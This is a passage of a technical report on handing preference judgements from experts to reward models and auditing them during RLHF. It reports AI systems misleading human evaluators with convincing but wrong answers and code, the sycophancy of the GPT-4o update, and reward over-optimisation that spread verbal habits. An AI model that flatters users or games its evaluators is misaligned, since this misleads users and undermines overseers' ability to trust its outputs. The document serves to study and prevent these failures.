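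After training, the policy's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students found them harder to read and relied more on their own tests. One such program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the untrained policy's attempt. The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so they were not being lazy. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the policies became more accurate and misled the judges far less often, which indicates that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

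### A dispute over the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the reading result may come from a flawed set-up. They found that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which they estimate made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. On those questions, the policy could not find the right answer and the reward model could not identify it, so the policy could improve its reward only by sounding more convincing.

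Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy that reasoned step by step, and the full passage for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human judgements or test the specific reward model. In the programming task, the training code truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense code. But the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

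In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team said they hid the passage to imitate real judges, who don't have time to check a long document against every answer. This is true of some labelling work, but the paper had presented its set-up as ordinary practice and had not mentioned that the passage was hidden.

The reading result is therefore best treated as evidence about judges who can't see the facts, and it doesn't measure how often ordinary training misleads people. The programming result is stronger, because the students could run the code and were still fooled more often. Neither result shows that an experienced specialist with a few hours to check the work would have been fooled, and both come from small, old models.

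### Experts and the people they stand in for

Experts and the public can disagree widely even without time pressure. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared passages by trained writers with passages by AI models that had examples of the style to imitate. Expert judges preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of comparisons, while lay judges did so in 44.0%. If both groups judged the same pairs, their majority verdicts must have differed on at least 38.7% of them, so a scorer that always agreed with the expert majority would match the lay majority at most 61.3% of the time.

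Neither group was wrong: a literary magazine might want a scorer that matches the experts, and a publisher of airport novels might want one that matches general readers. General readers are also harder to match because they agree with one another less. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in writing had a kappa of 0.41 with one another on quality, while 516 general readers had a kappa of only 0.08. The general readers leaned towards the AI passages on average, but they agreed so little that the average describes few of them. The gap between the groups can also change. In the first study, it shrank from 38.7 points to 6.7 when the AI models were fine-tuned on an author's books, mostly because the experts switched to preferring the AI passages.

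In medicine, the public's preferences can conflict with its interests. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that replies to patients that were rated more empathetic sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm. A reward based on patients' impressions could favour such replies, while one based on doctors' verdicts might undervalue kindness.

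*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this problem to the assumption that a number can represent human values. A choice between two answers records what one person preferred at one moment, but preferences change with time and context.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded that Sunday by changing the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

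OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the increase in sycophancy to several adjustments that had looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the adjustments weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers.

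OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the good results over the testers' vague unease and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good.

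Lambert (2025) infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks, and that the policy over-optimised it. Lambert thinks researchers are so used to trusting what they can measure that a long list of good scores easily outweighs a tester's intuition.

A scorer could have predicted the clicks perfectly and still caused this, because the clicks rewarded behaviour that OpenAI discourages in its published guidelines. But the judges were users, and some of the experts noticed that something was wrong, so the episode is, if anything, a reason to listen to experts. How much the clicks contributed is also uncertain, since OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated their effect.

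### What a majority label leaves out

Suppose 70% of users want a short answer and 30% want every step explained. A reward model that always prefers the short answer agrees with 70% of users, while two randomly chosen users agree with each other only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The reward model therefore beats the human baseline by 12 points, even though it always picks the wrong answer for the other 30% of users. A policy fully optimised against this reward model would never explain the steps, even to users who want them.

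*PAFO* (2026) notes that even without an explicit vote, a reward model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the preferences of the largest group and serve smaller groups poorly. Its remedy starts by training that model further on each smaller group's data, giving each group a separate reward model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) warns that averaging ratings can erase minority views just as majority voting can.

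The group-wise replacement tests described earlier can expose the problem, but only for groups that the developer thought to separate. Minority views also shouldn't always influence the reward. If 30% of doctors pick the wrong dose, using the majority label correctly excludes their error. Somebody has to decide which disagreements are about facts and which are about what people want, because agreement scores don't distinguish between them.

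### A trait in one pair in a hundred

Like the invented sources in the earlier example, a rare stylistic habit barely affects measured agreement. If one answer in 200 compliments the user, about 1% of random pairs include a compliment in only one answer, so those pairs can change the scorer's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Training can make the habit far more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about a policy that maximises its reward minus a KL penalty. The best such policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / penalty weight), then rescales. If the scorer gives every answer with the habit the same bonus, and the answers are otherwise equally good, it follows that

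odds of the habit after training = odds before × exp(bonus / penalty weight)

Take a bonus of 0.5, which under the Bradley-Terry model gives an answer with the habit a 62% chance of beating an equally good answer without it:

| Weight of the KL penalty | Share of answers with the habit |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

Real training runs usually stop before they reach this optimum, so the table shows which way training pushes the policy but doesn't predict how far it will go. With no penalty, even a tiny bonus would decide between two equally good answers. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when several answers are nearly tied, a tiny change in reward can abruptly change the best policy. Rewarding the policy for keeping its choices varied makes the change gradual but somewhat reduces quality.

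Sycophancy follows the same pattern. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, produced 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n selection then made the policy more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. A developer who saw only the overall average would correctly conclude that the reward models usually favour corrections, but would miss that training does harm on about a third of the questions.

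Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty for agreement that stops agreement from increasing. In the example above, this penalty equals the bonus, 0.5. But applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

### How much the labels are to blame

Human preference for agreeable answers is small on average and depends heavily on who is choosing. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets of human choices. An automated grader recorded whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The figures below are the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one:

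| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (website visitors) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Agreeing with a valid claim is usually right, so much of the average is harmless. The problem is in the last column, where Chatbot Arena shows a much stronger preference than HH-RLHF for agreeing with users who are wrong about a moral or personal matter, despite its lower average. A reward model that copied this preference would learn to side with the user in such cases. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so we can't attribute the contrast to the judges alone. None of the three datasets is made up of specialists' judgments.

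Even perfect labels might not have prevented sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of it was already present once the models had learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that every model deferred to claims in the question before any fine-tuning, while dropping a correct answer when the user objects appeared mostly afterwards.

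These results weaken the claim that human judges taught models to flatter. They don't refute the amplification argument, because the preference stages in these models mostly used methods like DPO instead of reinforcement learning against a scorer. They also add a reason for concern about the scorer. If a policy already has a bad habit when this training starts, the scorer needs to penalise it, but a scorer that neither rewards nor penalises the habit can have almost the same measured agreement.

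### Goblins

In a stranger case, users complained after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the search. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming. OpenAI looked again after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

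As OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts, the creatures clustered in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblins, which works out at nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. The company compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy style scored the creature outputs higher on average. (This is a share of datasets, so the reward may have favoured the creatures in a smaller or larger share of individual pairs.)

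The habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs as examples for later models to imitate, and it found many goblins in the data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

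Experts might have agreed with this reward. OpenAI remarks that a single goblin can be charming, and an expert who compares two playful answers may reasonably choose the one with the goblin, and may do so in every pair. The fault appears only when the same joke turns up in thousands of answers, which a label on one pair can't capture. The case doesn't show that a scorer passed a test against experts and then failed, because OpenAI gives no agreement figure for the reward and doesn't explain whether its verdicts came from people or from a model.

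### Whether better judgement would solve it

The obvious reply is that these are arguments for improving expert judgement, and that agreement with experts is still the best test where no better reference exists. Experts can be given more time, better tools, discussion with colleagues and data on what happened afterwards.

This reply is largely right when the judges were hurried. In the programming task, replacing the students' quick checks with a full set of tests removed most of the problem. In the reading task, accuracy improved greatly once the scorer could see the passage. Thorough verdicts take longer, but a developer can use them for the test even if the training labels are quick. At two hours each, 300 thorough verdicts take 600 hours, which is feasible for an important scorer, whereas 82,000 training pairs would take 164,000.

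Discussion is less dependable, since it did not raise agreement overall in *TASTE*. Outcome data can correct an error that all the experts share, but a patient's recovery takes time to observe and has many causes besides the advice. Outcomes can also measure the wrong thing. A thumbs-up is a kind of outcome, but it records how users felt about an answer before they acted on it.

Better judgement does little to solve the other problems. More time won't make trained writers share the tastes of general readers, or turn a minority into a majority. The developer can only change whose verdicts count, or collect them differently. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who label answers to their own questions reward agreement more, because they share the misconception in the question. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, making a similar suggestion and calling the issue understudied.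 Developers could test this cheaply by having the people who wrote the questions and other people label the same pairs of answers.

Small biases need a test aimed at them. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the race or sex mentioned in a prompt, kept the answer identical, and found that a public reward model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. A bonus that is the same for every answer to a prompt cancels out in GRPO. But the reward model also scored answers higher when the policy had written them for that version of the prompt. This second effect does change GRPO's updates, so the policy learns to treat the groups differently. Matched pairs are efficient, because a developer would need 30,000 random pairs to find 300 that contain a trait present in 1% of them. But somebody has to suspect the trait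 first, as the safety researcher did with the goblins.

Where expert opinion is the best reference, a reward model that matches it may show no measurable loss at the time of the test. But experts can change their minds when they see what their preferences lead to. A frozen reward model gives the fiftieth goblin the same bonus as the first, even though a person who liked the first will be tired of them by then.

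## Handing over part of the work and checking it afterwards

Experts can notice a fault that builds up over thousands of answers only if some of them keep reading answers after the handover. A developer can keep experts involved by giving the reward model only the items it scores reliably and by having experts check samples of its work while training continues.

### Dividing the work by confidence

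Instead of dividing the work by subject, a developer can use confidence-based escalation, which sends experts whichever items the scorer is unsure about.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to set the confidence threshold so that the accepted verdicts meet a chosen level of agreement. The developer starts with a sample of pairs that people have labelled, and a very strict threshold. At each threshold, the developer counts how often the scorer disagrees with people on the pairs it would accept, then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for chance. The developer loosens the threshold until that limit exceeds the target, and uses the last threshold that passed. The guarantee is

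P(scorer agrees with the human majority, given that it accepts the pair) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the largest acceptable disagreement rate. The guarantee can fail if the labelled sample happens to be misleading, but the developer chooses how often to allow this. Jung and colleagues allowed 10%.

Suppose the target is 85% agreement, which allows 15% disagreement, and the developer has 500 labelled pairs. At a strict threshold, the scorer accepts 200 pairs and disagrees with the experts on 20. The observed disagreement is 10% and the upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold passes. At a looser threshold, it accepts 300 pairs and disagrees on 39. The observed disagreement is 13%, but the upper limit is about 16%, so the threshold fails. The developer therefore keeps the stricter threshold, and experts judge the other 60% of pairs. In the experiments, relying on the observed rate alone missed the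 target in roughly half of the runs in which the method accepted a useful share of pairs.

Jung and colleagues used a chain of judges. A small model, Mistral-7B, judged each pair first and passed it to GPT-3.5 if unsure, which could pass it on to GPT-4. If GPT-4 was also unsure, nobody judged the pair. In a developer's pipeline, these last pairs would go to experts. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of pairs. The chain could do better by judging fewer:

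| Target agreement | Share of pairs the chain judged |
|---|---|
| 75% | 91% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 85% | 55% |
| 90% | 32% |

In these runs, the labelled sample and the test used answers from different models, and the chain still met each target more than 90% of the time.

The share of the work that the scorer can keep depends on how well its confidence separates good verdicts from bad ones. GPT-4's own probabilities were overconfident, with a calibration error of 22 percentage points on one dataset. Jung and colleagues reduced this to about 10 by prompting the model to imitate five different annotators, showing it a few of each annotator's choices, and averaging the results. *SCOPE* (2026), which builds on this work, estimates confidence from the scorer's preferences when the two answers are shown in each order.

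The pairs left for experts are also harder for people. When Jung and colleagues collected several human labels per pair, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on pairs the chain judged, compared with 82% on pairs it declined. A single expert's verdict on these pairs is therefore less reliable, and a developer may need two or three for each.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs are a random sample of the pairs the scorer will judge. Training breaks this assumption because the policy changes. The test with different models is encouraging, but nobody had optimised those models' answers against the judges. Training can move the policy towards answers that the scorer overrates with high confidence, and these answers never reach an expert.

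A scorer's confidence can also be misleading when the scorer and policy are related. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes judges that are overconfident about answers from their own model family, and corrects their confidence separately for groups like this. Even a correct guarantee covers only average agreement. A scorer could reach 85% agreement overall with 90% on tone and 60% on drug doses, so a developer should keep a fixed rule for dangerous subjects, however confident the scorer is. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) also notes that guaranteeing agreement with people does not guarantee correctness.

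Timing also limits escalation. If developers sent even a third of the 2,048 comparisons per step described earlier for *Nemotron 3 Nano* to experts, the experts would have to judge nearly 700 before the next step could start. Escalation therefore suits preference data that developers label in advance. During reinforcement learning, developers can exclude prompts where the scorer is uncertain from the update and queue them for experts, whose labels then help retrain the scorer.

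### Sending people the labels that look wrong

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to find the labels that most needed human attention. GPT-4o first labelled all the preference pairs, and the team trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the same pairs by how much higher the reward model scored the response GPT-4o had preferred. Labels with a large margin were usually right, while those with a small or negative margin were often wrong.

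The method automatically flips the most strongly contradicted labels and gives people the pairs just above them to label. The next reward model is trained on the human labels, each repeated several times to give it more weight, and on the machine labels that look reliable. The cycle then repeats.

With human labels for 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot conversations, accuracy on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. For summaries of Reddit posts, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped far less. Xu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on each set of labels, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the policy before DPO:

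| Source of labels | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

However, Xu and colleagues had changed some of the "human" labels. They considered many of the originals mistaken, so they trained a reward model on them and reversed every label that differed from its prediction, 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels. They treated the resulting labels as the truth throughout. This probably made the labels easier for another reward model to predict, and it replaced human judgement on the pairs that are hardest to learn. The simulated annotators were also perfectly consistent on hard pairs, unlike real experts. The results support targeting human effort, but they don't establish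 that 6% or 7% would be enough with real experts.

How the developer uses the corrections also matters. In a version that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy on conversations from 75.0% to 87.7%. A run that used the same number of human labels per round, but didn't repeat them or remove doubtful machine labels, reached only 75.8%.

### Human examples that guide machine labels

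*Skywork-Reward-V2* used at most a few hundred thousand human-checked pairs to help produce 26 million training pairs. In each of eight rounds, the team tested the current reward model on the human-checked pairs and looked for unlabelled pairs similar to those it got wrong. Language models labelled these new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team then filtered tens of millions of public pairs without further human work, using the final reward model, a second reward model trained only on human-checked pairs, and more labels from language models.

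In an experiment on one round, the reward model improved more when humans guided or checked the labelling. Labels from language models alone raised its average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples added another 0.9, and direct human checking raised the score by 2.3 over the starting model. When shown human-checked examples, the language models matched existing human-checked labels on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 75% and 63% without them.

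People working without language model tools matched those labels only 81% and 76% of the time. The people who made the reference labels had used such tools and had read guidance written by language models, so this doesn't show that the machines judged better than people.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* also divided the work differently from confidence-based escalation. Its annotators concentrated on objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Fewer than 20 people did the work, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. A developer with a contested subject or expensive specialists can't count on the same price, or on the scorer having learned anything about the discarded cases.

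### Relabelling when the expert's scores fall

The methods above decide who labels which pairs, while Ye and Benton studied when to ask for more expert judgement during a training run. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the best first experiment to run on a proposal in AI alignment research. A stronger model stood in for the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for plans. It reviewed each answer in detail and rated it out of 100. The scorer, a copy of the model being trained, was much weaker than this expert.

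In one version of the protocol, the scorer learns only through its instructions:

1. The policy writes fresh answers and the expert reviews some of them.
2. The developer turns the reviews into grading instructions, such as a rubric. Ye and Benton generated 10 or 20 candidates in parallel and kept the three whose scores correlated best with the expert's.
3. The policy trains for 50 steps against the average of the three.
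4. The expert scores about 100 fresh answers. If the average has not fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check, training continues from step 3. If it has, training stops and the process returns to step 1, where new reviews update the scorer before training resumes.

Frequent checks matter because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse once it had happened.

In the other version, the developer fine-tunes the scorer on the expert's reviews to produce similar reviews and scores. These scorers were more robust, and Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for a decline. For stories, the setting with the fewest reviews used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more every 500 steps.

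To measure success, they also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 graded answers and raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table gives the share of that improvement each method recovered:

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original scorer, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert reviews | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
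| Fine-tuning, fewer reviews | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, more reviews | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the scorer's instructions helped with stories, mostly in the first round, but did no better on research plans than leaving the scorer unchanged. This method used most of its expert budget to choose instructions and check for over-optimisation. Fine-tuning the scorer worked much better on both tasks, although training on too few reviews at first made it worse.

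Written reviews were far more useful than scores alone. A scorer trained only on the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as the setting that used the most. Scorers trained on the written feedback without the scores recovered about 80% of the improvement with a small fraction of that data. Part of the difference may come from the type of scorer, because the first one produced a number directly and the others wrote out their reasoning.

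Ye and Benton found that choosing difficult answers for review did not help, whereas Xu and colleagues found in RLTHF that it did. Both results can be right, because Ye and Benton tried it only when selecting a handful of examples for the scorer's instructions, while Xu and colleagues corrected thousands of labels.

Real experts would make the protocol slower and less predictable. If a person needed 20 minutes to read a story and write a review, the first 3,000 reviews would take 1,000 hours. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and results varied between runs.

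### Correlation during training

During these runs, Ye and Benton tracked the per-prompt correlation between the scorer and the expert. The correlation fell as training went on, and faster for scorers that were easier to exploit. For stories, each round of fine-tuning raised it again on the current policy's answers, while updated instructions generally left it below its starting level. For research plans, further rounds of fine-tuning or updated instructions often did little to raise it.

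Among scorers built in similar ways, a higher correlation usually led to a better policy. But in later rounds with rubrics, the expert's score sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive. An estimate based on the direction of each training step also kept predicting gains during declines. Ye and Benton suggest that quality rises gradually but can collapse suddenly, for example when stories become incoherent or far too long.

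Another experiment shows that testing scorers before training can reveal little about how well they will work during it. Ye and Benton took scorers from successive rounds of fine-tuning and trained a new policy from scratch with each. At the start, all the scorers correlated about equally well with the expert. After several hundred steps, the scorers from later rounds agreed with the expert much better. Policies trained with the second- and third-round scorers recovered the full improvement, but the policy trained with the first-round scorer, which had seen only the original policy's answers, did not.

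### How large an audit needs to be

An audit sample is a random set of new answers that experts judge after the handover. Suppose the scorer agreed with experts on 75% of pairs in the initial replacement test. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, the developer raises the alarm if agreement in the audit falls below

75% − 1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / n)

where n is the number of independent pairs. The line is 67.9% for 100 pairs and 70.9% for 300. The chance of noticing a real fall is then:

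| Pairs in the audit | Fall to 70% | Fall to 65% | Fall to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 50% | 76% |
| 100 | 32% | 73% | 95% |
| 300 | 63% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

An audit of 100 pairs therefore misses a ten-point fall about a quarter of the time. These figures treat the original 75% as exact. If it was estimated from 300 pairs, a test that accounts for its uncertainty detects the same fall only 63% of the time with 100 audit pairs and 87% of the time with 300.

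Repeating an audit also raises the chance of a false alarm. If agreement with the experts hasn't changed, ten audits at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing at the 1% level reduces this to about 10%, and an audit of 300 pairs would still detect a fall in agreement from 75% to 65% about 94% of the time.

### What experts should see

Experts must audit a random sample of the answers that the reward model judges alone. These answers must come from the current policy, because results on old answers don't show how the reward model performs on new ones. If uncertain pairs already go to experts, the audit should cover the pairs the reward model is confident about, since nobody else checks those. A sample of suspicious answers is useful for finding faults but can't be used to estimate overall agreement.

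Experts should judge without seeing the scorer's verdict. Suppose true agreement has fallen to 65%, but experts who see the verdict go along with it in 30% of the cases where they would have disagreed. Measured agreement is then 65% + 0.3 × 35%, or 75.5%, which hides the fall. Guidance written by a language model could have a similar effect. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, such guidance and other tools made human labels more useful for training, but an audit needs judgements that are independent of the scorer. Experts can still use reference books, run code or search for sources.

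Experts should write a few criteria for the audit before the run, and the developer should keep them out of the scorer's instructions and training data. In the medical study described earlier, scores rose on criteria like those in the reward but fell on the physicians' separate criteria. Once the developer uses a criterion to repair the scorer, it becomes part of training and the audit needs a new one. Experts should also read some answers in batches and say what bothers them, because a repeated joke or phrase is easy to miss when comparing only two answers.

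A second expert should label part of each audit, because the rate at which experts agree with each other can also change as the policy's answers change. Experts should also compare the current policy's answers with an earlier checkpoint's, because their agreement with the reward model doesn't show whether the policy has improved.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few expert ones

Experts can judge only a few hundred of these comparisons between checkpoints, while the scorer can judge thousands but may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two. It uses the expert sample to measure the scorer's average error, then subtracts that error from the scorer's result on the large set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the version for yes-or-no labels:

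corrected rate = scorer's rate on the large set − average of (scorer's label − expert's label) on the expert sample

Suppose the scorer prefers the new policy to the old one in 70% of 10,000 pairs. Experts judge another 300 random pairs. In 45 of these, the scorer prefers the new policy and the expert prefers the old one, and in 15 their preferences are reversed. The scorer therefore overstates the new policy's win rate by (45 − 15)/300, or 10 points, and the corrected win rate is 60%.

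The margin of error is about 5.0 points, compared with 5.5 for the 300 expert labels alone. The improvement is small because the scorer disagrees with the experts on a fifth of the pairs. With a worse scorer, the simple correction can be less precise than using the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the scorer's labels by a weight, λ, that depends on how informative they are. Here the best weight is about 0.6, which reduces the margin to 4.6 points.

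The value of the scorer's labels rises steeply with agreement. If both judges choose each side half the time and the machine-labelled set is very large, 300 expert labels combined with the scorer's labels are as precise as the following number of expert labels alone:

| Agreement between scorer and expert | Equivalent number of expert labels |
|---|---|
| 65% | 330 |
| 75% | 400 |
| 85% | 590 |
| 95% | 1,580 |

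A developer who treats all 10,000 machine labels as expert labels will plan too small an audit. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of expert labels needed, given the size of the machine-labelled set.

The correction works even if the scorer is badly biased, provided that the expert sample is random and comes from the same policies as the large set. But it corrects only the average and doesn't identify which answers the scorer overrated, so a developer can use it to measure progress but not to fix the reward used in training.

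### A worked handover plan

Suppose a developer is training a model to answer health questions. The run will last 400 steps, with 2,048 comparisons per step. Doctors cost $100 an hour and need five minutes to judge each comparison.

The scorer judges answers to general health questions. Doctors judge answers to questions about drug doses, emergencies and young children, which the developer leaves out of the reinforcement learning run. The doctors compare 2,000 pairs of these answers, and the developer uses their labels for separate training.

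To set a baseline, three doctors each label the same 300 pairs of current answers to training prompts. They agree with one another on 76% of pairs, and the scorer agrees with them on 75%.

Before seeing any results, the developer sets the margin, the largest acceptable loss in the replacement test, at eight points. This is about the smallest loss that 300 pairs can reliably rule out under the assumptions used earlier. The scorer passes the replacement test with this margin.

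Quality can fall early, so the developer pauses for audits at steps 25, 50, 100, 200, 300 and 400. In each audit, one doctor labels each of 300 random pairs without seeing the scorer's verdict, and a second doctor relabels 100 of them. Doctors also compare the current policy with the last approved checkpoint on 200 prompts, using criteria the scorer was never given. Each audit takes 600 verdicts, or 50 hours of doctors' time.

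Triggers. The developer stops training and returns to the last approved checkpoint if any of the following happens:

- The scorer agrees with doctors on 207 or fewer of the 300 pairs. If true agreement is still 75%, the chance of this is about 1%. If it has fallen to 65%, the chance is about 94%.
- Doctors prefer the current policy on 83 or fewer of the 200 prompts. The chance is about 1% if the two versions are equally good, and 69% if doctors prefer the current one only 40% of the time.
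- A doctor finds dangerous advice that the scorer preferred to a safe answer. Doctors then take back that whole class of question, whatever the average agreement.

After a stop, doctors label 3,000 pairs of the stopped policy's answers. The developer retrains the scorer on them and repeats the replacement test on 300 fresh pairs. Changing the scorer's instructions or adding a new kind of question also requires a new test. Over six audits, the two statistical triggers together have about an 11% chance of raising a false alarm.

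Cost. The budget includes one full round of retraining:

| Item | Verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and replacement test | 900 | $7,500 |
| Six audits | 3,600 | $30,000 |
| Questions that doctors keep | 2,000 | $16,700 |
| Reserve for one retraining and retest | 3,900 | $32,500 |
| Total | 10,400 | $86,700 |

Having doctors make all 819,200 comparisons in the run would cost about $6.8 million, so the plan saves almost 99% of that. But the audits alone cost four times as much as the test that allowed the handover, so a developer who budgets only for the test will have no money to check whether its result still holds.
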